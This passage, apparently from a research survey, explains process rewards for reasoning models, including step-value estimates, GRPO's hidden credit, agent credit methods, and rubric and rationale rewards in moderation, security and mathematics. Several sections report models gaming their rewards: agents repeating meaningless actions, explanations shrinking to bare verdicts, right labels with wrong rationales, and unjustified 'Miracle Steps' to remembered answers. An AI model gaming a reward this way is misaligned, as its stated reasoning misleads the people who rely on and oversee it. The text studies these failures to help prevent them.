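$$\text{value}(s) = V(c + s) - V(c)$$

Suppose 4 of 16 continuations sampled before a step succeed, and 12 of 16 sampled after it succeed. The estimated chance of success rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so the step gets a reward of +0.5. If the next step lowers the count to 10 of 16, its reward is −0.125. If the step after that finishes the problem correctly, the chance of success becomes 1 and the reward is +0.375.

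The three values add up to 0.75, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting success rate of 0.25. The same relationship holds for any chain, because each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once. GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation would also give the whole chain an advantage of 0.75 if a quarter of the group succeeded. Step values therefore divide the same total credit among the steps, giving most of it to the step that raised the success rate most.

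Using the change in *V* is important because a reward equal to *V* itself would give a model in a strong position credit for every extra line it wrote, even a restatement of the question. Jia and colleagues prove that rewards of that kind can lead training to a worse policy, whereas the change in success probability, which they call the advantage function, is safe to use. This holds even if a different policy writes the continuations, because the changes still add up to the final reward minus a constant.

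The estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, the standard error of the +0.5 is about 0.15, so that step clearly helped, but the −0.125 could easily be chance. At 16 continuations per step, a chain of 20 steps needs 320, and a group of eight such chains needs 2,560. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) addresses the noise by treating the counts as evidence about an unknown success rate and averaging the predictions of several reward models.

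### From Math-Shepherd to GRPO's hidden step rewards

Math-Shepherd (2024) used continuations to label steps without paying people to do it. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, it estimates whether a step is correct by checking if continuations from that step can reach the right answer. A PRM then learns to predict these labels, so it can score new chains without any continuations. But the labels depend on the abilities of the model that wrote the continuations, and the PRM stays the same while the policy keeps changing.

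VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2025), a version of PPO, instead samples fresh continuations from the current policy during training and counts how many succeed. These counts replace PPO's second network, which is meant to predict the chance of success from each point in a chain. Such networks often predict nearly the same value for every early step, and Emadi argues that this is the best they can do with so little information.

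Setlur and colleagues (2024) called the change in success probability "progress" and had a separate policy, the prover, write the continuations. If the policy in training nearly always fails before and after a step, its own continuations show no difference, but a somewhat stronger prover might succeed more often after a useful step. The proof from Jia and colleagues supports using a separate prover, although it does not show which prover will make learning fastest.

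Cui and colleagues (2025) dispensed with continuations altogether. Their method, PRIME, derives what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls implicit process rewards from outcome labels and the policy's rollouts. A second language model, *q*, learns from whole chains to predict whether the answer is correct, and the reward for token *y<sub>t</sub>* compares *q* with a fixed reference model:

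$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{q(y_t \mid \text{text so far})}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid \text{text so far})}$$

where β sets the scale. Training fits the sum of these terms to the outcome, much as Jia and colleagues fit hidden step rewards to a total. A token then scores well if it is more typical of successful chains than the reference model would expect.

Conditional Reward Modeling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a product instead of a sum. The model estimates *h<sub>t</sub>*, the probability that step *t* is the first invalid one, given that none came before it. By the chain rule of probability, a chain of *T* steps contains no invalid step with probability

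$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

and the method links this product to the final outcome. Emadi's example shows why the product matters. In a chain of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be correct, the expected number of correct steps is 99, yet the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%. A reward that adds up step scores would rate such a chain as nearly perfect. However, if the product has to match the correctness of the answer, a chain that succeeds by luck must count as one without an invalid step.

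*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model to write a verdict on each step and on the whole solution, but rewards it only for the verdict on the whole solution. The step verdicts should improve when the model has to follow the steps to predict the outcome. If it can predict the outcome in an easier way, the reward doesn't train it to check the steps.

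Ordinary GRPO turns out to give some step-level credit already. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, consider rollouts that begin with exactly the same tokens. In the earlier group of eight attempts at 16/64, suppose that rollouts 1, 2 and 4 all open with the words "divide top and bottom by 16". Those words then receive +1.29 twice and −0.77 once. But the model's probabilities for the same words after the same question are a single set of numbers, so the three updates combine into one, with an average advantage of +0.60. That is also the result of putting the shared opening's own success rate, 2 out of 3, into the GRPO formula:

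$$\frac{0.667 - 0.375}{0.484} = +0.60$$

The opening thus gets credit according to how often it led to success, as if the other rollouts were its continuations. Sullivan and Koller prove that this holds exactly when each batch of rollouts produces a single update that weights every token equally.

When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with groups of six rollouts, only 12 of about 6,700 groups contained no shared opening. An opening counts as shared even if two rollouts have only their first word in common, so this does not mean that step credit was abundant. Two rollouts stop sharing credit once their wording differs, even if they have the same idea. The overlap grew considerably as training went on and the model's answers became more alike.

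Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in this hidden credit. If an opening is common but usually fails, GRPO pushes its probability down once for every rollout that contains it, including the rollout with the best result in the group. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share the same text up to that token. In one pair of runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% accuracy on five benchmarks with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with ordinary GRPO, compared with 51.8% before training. In the other pair, which penalised drift from the original model, it averaged 57.4% with λ-GRPO and 53.9% with ordinary GRPO.

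### Step credit for agents

Agents are a natural place to try step credit because their episodes are long and divide neatly into turns. Agents also offer signals that pure text lacks. For instance, an earlier method, GiGPO, compares actions that different rollouts took from the same state, such as the same room with the same objects in it. This needs no extra sampling, but as *ProCredit* (2026) points out, it works only where states recur. ProCredit reruns a task's acceptance checks after every turn and credits the turn with the change in the share of checks passed.

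DM-PRM, the method that Fan and colleagues developed, asks another model for its opinion. The judge is a commercial "decision model" that answers yes/no questions with a probability. It reads the log of an episode and answers one question about each turn: did this step make progress toward completing the task? If *p* is its answer for a step, and μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of its answers across all steps of the group, the step's advantage is

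$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(s,\ 0.1)}$$

where *w* is a weight. The second term can differ between steps even when all the rollouts fail. In one failed attempt at a kitchen task, the judge gave high scores to opening the fridge and taking the potato, and scores near zero to actions that had no effect.

This method raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld from 66.3% under GRPO to 90.0%, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in rooms not used in training. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. GiGPO reached 86.3% on ALFWorld and 66.1% on WebShop. Scoring the steps cost less than $20 per training run.

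The agent's success depended heavily on how its steps were judged. As a control, the researchers replaced the judge with a simple rule that gave 0 to any invalid, repeated or ineffective action and 1 to everything else. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects. These actions satisfied the rule because they always have some effect, but they do nothing for the task. Partway through training, the agent's success rate was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM, although each figure comes from a single run.

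Even with the decision model, the first version of the reward taught the agent to browse more and buy less on WebShop. An untrained agent buys the wrong products, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. To correct this, the researchers had to compare each step only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. The log given to the judge also shows whether the episode succeeded, so the judge's scores are partly based on hindsight.

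*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes ProVer, which uses a judge model only to choose which turns to test. The judge compares a successful rollout with failed ones from the same group and picks a stretch of up to four turns that may explain the different outcomes. ProVer then restores the environment to its state just before that stretch and runs eight continuations, and does the same from just after it. If the success rate is higher after the stretch, ProVer adds the increase to the advantage of the tokens in it.

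The table gives average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with a search tool, for policies with 2 and 4 billion parameters. SPO-chain also uses continuations, but at fixed points throughout successful rollouts. CriticSearch takes its step scores directly from a language model's verdicts.

| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
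| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The second row is the most useful control because it rules out extra sampling as the only reason ProVer does better. Choosing the stretch well also matters. When Jung and colleagues picked stretches at random for the 4B model, scores on all three tasks were 4 to 6 points lower than with the usual judge. ProVer tests only one stretch per group, so the policy generated only 2% to 17% more tokens than with GRPO.

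However, ProVer estimates each success rate from only eight continuations and keeps only positive differences. If a stretch changes nothing and the true success rate is 25% both before and after it, chance alone produces a positive difference 39% of the time. ProVer also needs at least one successful rollout in a group, so unlike DM-PRM, it cannot help when all of them fail.

Step credit does not always help. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) tested process rewards on small models that answer questions about video and found no consistent effect. In one case, the models seemed to get better at locating the objects they cited, by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two baseline runs with different random seeds differed by almost as much (0.015). Heavily weighted step credit made training unstable and gave the lowest accuracy of any version tested. The runs lasted only 1,000 training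 steps, which could have been too few to show a small benefit.

### A valuable step need not be valid

Suppose a model is working on a competition problem that appeared many times in its pretraining data, and 4 of 16 continuations succeed. The model then writes that this is a well-known problem whose answer is 204. All 16 continuations now succeed, so the step earns +0.75, more than the useful step in the earlier example. If the model then proves a case it had assumed, all 16 continuations still succeed, so the proof earns nothing.

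More continuations would only measure this more precisely. Exact step values add up to the final reward minus the starting success rate, so every chain that reaches the correct answer to a given question earns the same total, whether or not its reasoning is sound. These values can help a policy find correct answers sooner and stop it from reinforcing wasted steps, but they cannot make it prefer a derivation to a remembered answer that works equally well. A judge's progress scores, as in DM-PRM, need not add up this way, but judging progress gives no particular reason to penalize a remembered answer either.

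Using a different prover to write the continuations helps only a little. A step that just names the competition and the year will score near zero, because a prover that has not memorised the problem gains nothing from it. But any prover can copy an answer stated in the step, so such a step can still score well.

Another approach is to hide the model's own words from the scorer. Some methods for search agents reward a turn by how much it raises a model's estimated probability of the reference answer. This avoids sampling continuations, but it would also reward an agent for writing the answer down. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) computes that probability from the question and the retrieved documents, leaving out the agent's thoughts and queries. A remembered answer then earns no credit unless the agent finds a document that supports it. The method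 relies on evidence from outside the model, so it doesn't carry over to mathematical arguments, where the evidence is the model's own words.

Wang and colleagues tried to reward sound reasoning by testing whether each step is robust. They add random noise to the model's internal state at the end of a step and give a higher reward if the model's predicted answers barely change. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 71.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.6% for GRPO. But those scores measure correct answers rather than sound reasoning, and a firmly memorized answer should also change little under a small amount of noise. A second term in the reward is meant to stop uninformative steps from scoring well just because they are stable. It compares the size of the internal state before and after the noise is added, but the noise is always scaled to the state, so the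 expected ratio is the same for every step and the term can't, on average, separate informative steps from uninformative ones.

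## Classification tasks: correct labels with empty or wrong explanations

A model usually can't answer a competition problem without working it out unless it has seen the answer before. In a classification task, it can guess, because the answer is one of a few labels, such as "breaks the rules" or "does not". If one label is much more common than the others, always choosing it is right most of the time. When lucky guesses are frequent, as in the earlier yes/no example, a correctness reward favors sound reasoning less strongly.

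The explanation behind a label is also hard to check automatically. A program can run code or redo a sum, but content moderation has no "safety compiler" to test each step of a model's reasoning, as Liu, Lu and colleagues point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025). Developers therefore often reward label accuracy alone.

Software security has the same difficulty. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to decide whether C and C++ code contains a security flaw. A model can correctly call a piece of code vulnerable while blaming a harmless line, so they compared four rewards. The simplest paid +1 for the right yes/no label and −1 for the wrong one. A stricter reward required the right type of flaw, but common types such as buffer overflows are still easy to guess. Another used a judge model to check whether the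 stated root cause matched the public record of the flaw. The most detailed used a checklist written for each piece of code:

$$R = 0.4\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{location}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{explanation}}$$

Here *r*<sub>type</sub> is +1 or −1, and the other two terms are 0, 0.5 or 1. A model that names the right type of flaw but gets everything else wrong earns 0.4, and a fully correct analysis earns 1.

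Rewarding the label alone led to reward hacking, and judging the root cause gave a more reliable signal. The checklists made training more efficient, but another model had to write one for every example. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the default judge in both training and the final evaluation, which favours the rewards that relied on its judgments.

The dataset also makes guessing easy to detect, because it pairs each vulnerable piece of code with its patched version. A model that always answers "vulnerable" gets half the labels right but never gets both members of a pair right. A model that guesses at random gets both right only a quarter of the time.

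### Explanations that shrink

Liu and colleagues at Meta used GRPO to train models on three moderation tasks from the company's products. The model reads a policy and some content, writes its reasoning and then gives a verdict. When the reward depended on matching the label, explanations shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many ended up as little more than the verdict.

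Measured factual errors also fell, but partly because the explanations were shorter. If each statement has a 5% chance of being false, an explanation with ten statements has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, while one with two statements has about a 10% chance. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning had not become better grounded in the policy.

Showing the models examples of good reasoning beforehand solved only part of the problem. Models that saw the examples kept a sensible structure, while the others increasingly invented or misread instructions. But the models that saw the examples also made more factual errors, in plausible explanations that supported the correct label.

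The researchers then combined four rewards with equal weights:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

The length term favours explanations whose length is within a target range. For the rubric term, a judge model or human annotators score the reasoning, checking, for instance, whether the explanation correctly compares two profile pictures. The table gives F1 scores for one task, with confidence intervals in brackets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged items that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags.

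| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| With length added | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| With length and rubric added | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

On Qwen3 8B, the length term produced no gain by itself, and the whole gain came from adding the rubric. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which also takes images as input, the length term accounts for about half the gain. Longer explanations can evidently help a model classify, but not reliably.

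The intervals are wide, and those in the first and last rows overlap. If they are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, the gain of 0.12 on Qwen3 8B could be from about −0.01 to 0.25, and the gain of 0.13 on the other model could be from just above 0 to about 0.26. A real effect is likely, since both models improved, but its size is uncertain. Other training choices made a larger difference on the same task. When Liu and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024, the share of violations the model could catch at 90% precision rose from 18% to 81%. The F1 scores measure only the labels, so they do not show whether the longer explanations were true.

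Adding the four terms together lets a good explanation make up for a wrong label. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong label with an excellent explanation earns 0.75, while a correct label with almost no explanation earns 0.5.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter reward, which is 0 unless both the label and the explanation are right. They applied it to generative reward models, which compare two responses to a prompt, write a judgment and name the better response. Developers use these judgments as rewards in RLHF, so if a reward model relies on a misleading cue, the model trained with it can learn to exploit that cue.

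In one of their examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response offers sympathy and some advice in a bulleted list, while the other describes the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the first response, but only because bullet points are easy to read. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness: the label is right, but the rationale does not match a reference rationale. They measure it as a share of correct labels:

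$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{correct labels with a mismatched rationale}}{\text{all correct labels}}$$

Two judges with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they are spuriously correct. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences between responses, RRM-32B chose the better response 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, but their rates of spurious correctness were 59.0% and 40.0%, respectively. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The measured reward rose in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B got worse on outside tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

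The paper compared a reward for the correct label alone with one that also required a matching rationale, to train better judges. The table shows the results on HelpSteer3, in percent.

| Judge and training | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Label and rationale both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 |
| Label only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Label and rationale | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 |
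| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Label only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| Label and rationale | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |

Label-only training made the 14B judge slightly more accurate, but a larger share of its correct verdicts had the wrong rationale. This spurious correctness also rose by about 9 points on each of two other benchmarks. For the 8B judge, it changed by little more than 2 points on any benchmark, so the effect of label-only training is not always this large. Requiring a matching rationale reduced spurious correctness for both judges on all three benchmarks without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

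RLHF with the better judges also produced better models. Before RLHF, an 8B model averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and conversation. It reached 59.1 with the untrained 14B judge, 59.4 with the label-only version and 61.7 with the version trained on rationales. With the 8B judges, the scores were 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7, in the same order. Training the judge on labels alone therefore made almost no difference to the final model with the 14B judge and made it slightly worse with the 8B judge.

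Lai and colleagues also report that a judge's label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only weakly (0.37) with the performance of the models it trained. The share of cases where the judge got both the label and the rationale right had a correlation of 0.95. But the analysis covers only seven judges, and much of the difference comes from RRM-32B, which had good accuracy but a bad training outcome. For the other six, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 and 0.90, so checking rationales still predicts the outcome better, but by a much smaller margin.

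Much of this evidence also depends on Google's Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference rationales and, on the benchmarks, decided whether each judge's rationale matched them. Its own spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, the lowest of any model tested, as one would expect when a model grades itself against its own references. In a check of 53 cases, its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators. GPT-OSS-120B did the matching during training, so the judges were not trained directly on Gemini's matching decisions. But both training and the benchmarks used Gemini's references, so part of the improvement may consist of learning to give the reasons Gemini gives. The RLHF results are stronger evidence, because mathematics and coding scores do not depend on how Gemini grades rationales.

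The reference rationales vary in quality. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro summarised reviews by human annotators. For the other two benchmarks, it had only the label showing which response had won, and it generated a justification to fit. Li and colleagues found that explanations written this way can mislead models trained on them. They gave a teacher model the details of known security flaws and asked it to explain them, and models that learned to imitate those explanations began to report flaws that were not in the code. R-Align uses its rationales for grading rather than as text to imitate, so it will not necessarily have the same problem. However, the rationales can still contain reasons that the original annotators never had.

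A strict marking guide can also penalise valid reasoning. If the reference lists a calculation error, a judge that instead identifies a real failure to follow instructions gets no credit. Lai and colleagues accept that this can happen but think it is rare, because the strongest models mostly agree with the references. That agreement could also come from habits that large models share. Under the matching instructions, a rationale can fail for being vague as well as for being false, so a spurious correctness of 40% does not mean that 40% of correct verdicts were lucky guesses.

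### Reasons that people gave

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), an independent team mostly at Alibaba, found the same problem using human references. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they had GPT-5 split the written comments of HelpSteer3's annotators into separate reasons. The judge being tested lists its own reasons, and another model matches them with the human ones. Each reason can match only one other, so a single vague remark cannot count several times.

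In one comparison, two responses advertise a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second response, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the product. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second response. o3 found both faults and matched three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini matched none of them. It praised the second response for its emoji and for the heading "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the advertisements were that short.

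The team's reward multiplies the label reward by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{label}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in M} P_k$$

Here *n* is the number of human reasons, *M* contains the positions in the model's list where a reason matches a human one, and *P<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the model's first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the model gives three, of which the first and third match. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the model puts its unmatched reason first instead, the score drops to (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29, so the model scores higher when it puts the important reasons first. If the label is wrong, the reward is 0 regardless of the reasons.

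The judge's reasons matched 25% of the human ones on HelpSteer3 before training, 21% after label-only training, and 37% after training with the combined reward. Before training, 18% of the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. That share rose to 62% after label-only training and fell to almost zero with the combined reward. Training on the reasons alone also failed, because the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

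The judges that gave better reasons also gave better verdicts. Averaged over two benchmarks for judges, Qwen3-14B scored 82.9% with the combined reward and 76.8% with the label reward. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 84.6% and 80.3%. When the researchers used the larger judges for RLHF, the resulting models scored 69.1% on creative writing with the combined-reward judge and 62.0% with the label-reward judge. On a set of difficult prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

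These results support R-Align's main finding without relying on Gemini's rationales, although both teams used HelpSteer3 and trained Qwen models. Human references also have limits. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons, and some of the mismatch may come from valid points the annotators left out. The improvement transferred poorly to creative-writing comparisons by other annotators, where the combined reward raised the match only from 24% to 25%, though label-only training lowered it to 17%. Wang and colleagues also did not limit the number of reasons during training. Since an unmatched reason at the end of the list does not lower the score and a matched one raises it, the reward encourages the model to write long lists.

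### Diagnoses and recorded evidence

In medicine, a correct diagnosis with a false explanation can mislead a doctor who relies on the explanation. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions and found that it sometimes reached correct answers through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, although they did not measure how often. Besides correctness, their reward covered formatting, length and repetition, none of which depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

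Experts sometimes record the evidence behind their labels, and a program can then check a model's evidence without a judge. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) used such records to train models that rate how strongly published research links a gene to a disease. The five labels run from no known relationship to definitive. In the simplest version, the reward gave equal weight to how close the model's label was to the experts' and how well its list of evidence matched theirs.

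Label-only training raised a single Qwen3-4B model's label accuracy from 4.5% to 78.2% but lowered its evidence F1 score from 0.37 to 0.29. With the combined reward, accuracy was 78.6% and the evidence score was 0.56. The researchers tested three model sizes, each working alone or directing a set of specialist models. In all six cases, label-only training lowered the evidence score and the combined reward raised it above its starting value. Label accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points between the two rewards.

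High label accuracy does not show that a model weighed the evidence. After label-only training, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters labelled 77.7% of cases correctly, compared with 20.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training. The small model may have learned mainly which labels the experts tend to give.

*Fundus-R1* (2026), a study of models that interpret photographs of the retina, reports a clearer gain in accuracy. Adding a process reward raised the average score from 60.4 to 68.4, with the largest improvements on diagnosis. It also shortened the responses, so short responses alone do not indicate the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw. Experts put the finished model's rate of invented lesions at 25.6%, compared with 49.4% for a model trained without reasoning traces. This gap cannot be attributed to the process reward alone, because the two models also differed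 in other ways.

### Rewarding reasoning that changes the verdict

Even without a reference explanation, a developer can test whether written reasoning improved the verdict. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) built this test into the training of a model at the bank Capital One. The model checks users' messages to an AI system against a list of policies and decides, for each policy, whether the case is hard enough to need written reasoning. Whenever the model reasons during training, the researchers also sample a verdict from it without reasoning and compare the two verdicts.

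| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, on a hard case | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, on an easy case | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

A correct verdict without reasoning earns +1.0, so unnecessary reasoning on an easy case reduces the reward by 0.2. The highest reward, +1.5, goes to reasoning that turns a wrong verdict into a right one, even if the argument is false.

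To discourage this, a judge model rates the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the rating scales the reward by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5. A useful argument then earns 2.25 with the highest rating and 0.75 with the lowest, which is less than a correct verdict earns with no reasoning. To keep the model from exploiting the judge, a high rating cannot reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or increase the reward for unnecessary reasoning. If it could increase that reward, a polished explanation of an easy case could earn 1.2, more than the right answer alone.

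The reward mainly changed how often the model reasoned. Without the comparison between verdicts, the model soon reasoned on almost every policy. With the comparison and the quality judge, it reasoned on 37% of policies and reached an F1 score of 0.80, matching the versions that nearly always reasoned. With the comparison alone, it reasoned on 25% and scored 0.78. The reward therefore reduced computation more clearly than it improved the verdicts. Kazemi Rad and colleagues did not measure how often the reasoning was sound in these tests.

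Near the end of training, reasoning appeared to correct a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where Google's Gemma4-E4B used it, and to make a right verdict wrong in about 17%. Much of this could be chance, since the researchers sampled only one verdict without reasoning for each case. If reasoning had no effect and each verdict independently had a 70% chance of being right, reasoning would still appear to correct 21% of cases and spoil another 21%. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence that reasoning helped. That difference was about 6 percentage points for Gemma4-E4B and 2 for the other model tested, Nemotron-Nano-4B.

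## Mathematics: grading the whole solution

Most mathematics problems have far more possible answers than a moderation case, so a blind guess rarely succeeds. A model can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) catalogued the ways this happens in their paper *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a binary correctness reward and collected 680 of its solutions to competition and benchmark problems. After an automated pass proposed kinds of error, four annotators reviewed the solutions by hand and settled on six kinds of false positive.

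| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not 0, but the solution happens to be *x* = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Finds that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | After several confused lines, writes *x* = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
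| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some coincidences are harder to spot than the one with 16/64. In one problem, a point is reflected in the *x*-axis, moved up by 2 and reflected in the *y*-axis, and this round of three moves is done six times. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model counted each move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right because every two rounds return the point to where it was.

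These errors vary in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for dividing by *x* without comment, while a Miracle Step has no argument behind it. In one case, the model solved an equation, got *x* = −827, and then wrote the correct answer, *x* = 73, on the next line. A total count of false positives therefore mixes small gaps in rigour with answers that did not come from the reasoning.

### Where the missing answer comes from

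To test whether the model could produce the answers without working them out, Mang and colleagues made it respond immediately and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems where the model had used a Miracle Step and 63% for other false positives.

This is a correlation, and memory is only one possible explanation. The researchers doubt that the problems were simply easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of competition problems on its first attempt even with full working. They also doubt that the model was guessing, because many of the answers were formulas or functions. Informed estimation is harder to rule out, since for a problem with the answer 809, the model's candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a good estimate than a memory. The sample may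 also be small. If the comparison rests on the 21 Miracle Steps in the table, a 95% confidence interval around 83% would extend down to about 62%.

During training, a binary reward reinforces jumping to the correct answer, whether the model remembered it or estimated it well.

Larger models also produced false positives. The team chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Annotators read one response to each question from four leading models of the time. They found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems, because the researchers chose questions that had provoked false positives, and newer models have since replaced all four. The figure for o4-mini may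 also be too high, since its terse answers left out steps the annotators needed to see. Many of the flaws were failures of proof. On a question about the 2,023rd row of a number triangle, the solutions from Gemini and Claude treated a quantity as repeating because it had the same value at 21 as at 1, without proving that it kept repeating.

### Turning a marking scheme into a reward

Mang and colleagues replaced the binary reward with a score from a Rubric Reward Model, which marks the whole solution against criteria written for that problem. They built it in three stages.

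Gemini-2.5-Pro first wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. Its instructions required criteria that work for any valid method and describe something a marker can observe, so they banned the terms "rigor" and "clear thinking". The sample rubric is for a proof that four given points form a square. Naming the properties to be proved earns 1 point, calculating them earns up to 6, and drawing the conclusion from a stated definition or theorem earns up to 3. Showing only that all four sides are equal does not earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus. The team dropped problems where Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference.

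Gemini then marked solutions from several models against these rubrics. People checked 1,320 of its marks and found 1,301 accurate. Finally, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce the marks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1 - \frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{Gemini's score}|}{10}$$

The finished judge reads the question, the rubric and the solution, writes an analysis, and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Its prompt does not contain the reference answer, so a wrong answer loses marks only where the rubric covers the error.

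The judge detected false positives with an F1 score of 0.69. An untrained Qwen3-4B given descriptions of the six kinds of error reached 0.55, and a process reward model reached 0.38. Among solutions with a perfect score of 10, 17.6% were still false positives, compared with 98.2% of those that scored 0.

In training, the score divided by 10 replaced the 0/1 reward, and everything else stayed the same. Each version trained for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. The main measure was Verified Pass@N, which, like CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a judge accepts the reasoning. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% with the binary reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward, or roughly 8 and 19 of the 30 problems.

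Much of that gain seems to come from finding more correct answers. The gap between ordinary and verified scores narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points. If those figures also refer to 1,024 attempts, the ordinary score rose from about 58% to 84%. That rise would account for 26 of the 36 points, and sounder reasoning behind correct answers would account for the other 10.

The mix of errors changed too. Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more opportunities for mistakes. On the problem with the moving point, for example, the rubric-trained model proved that two rounds cancel out and gave the right answer, then made an arithmetic mistake in an optional check at the end. The judge counted this as a false positive, although the proof did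 not depend on the check.

### How far to trust the measurement

Gemini-2.5-Pro also determined which solutions counted as verified, so the result depends on its accuracy. For comparison, human annotators graded 859 solutions with correct answers. Gemini flagged 93 of the 555 solutions whose reasoning the annotators accepted and missed 9 of the 304 they rejected. It is therefore strict, and the annotators accepted the reasoning in about a quarter of the solutions it flagged.

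With 1,024 attempts, the judge's rare misses matter more than its frequent false alarms, because a problem counts as solved if even one solution is accepted. If the judge independently misses each unsound solution with a 3% probability, a problem with 30 unsound solutions that reach the right answer has a 60% chance of counting as solved. These misses do not explain the improvement. The published precision figures imply that eight of the nine misses were on solutions from the outcome-trained model, so they should have helped the baseline more.

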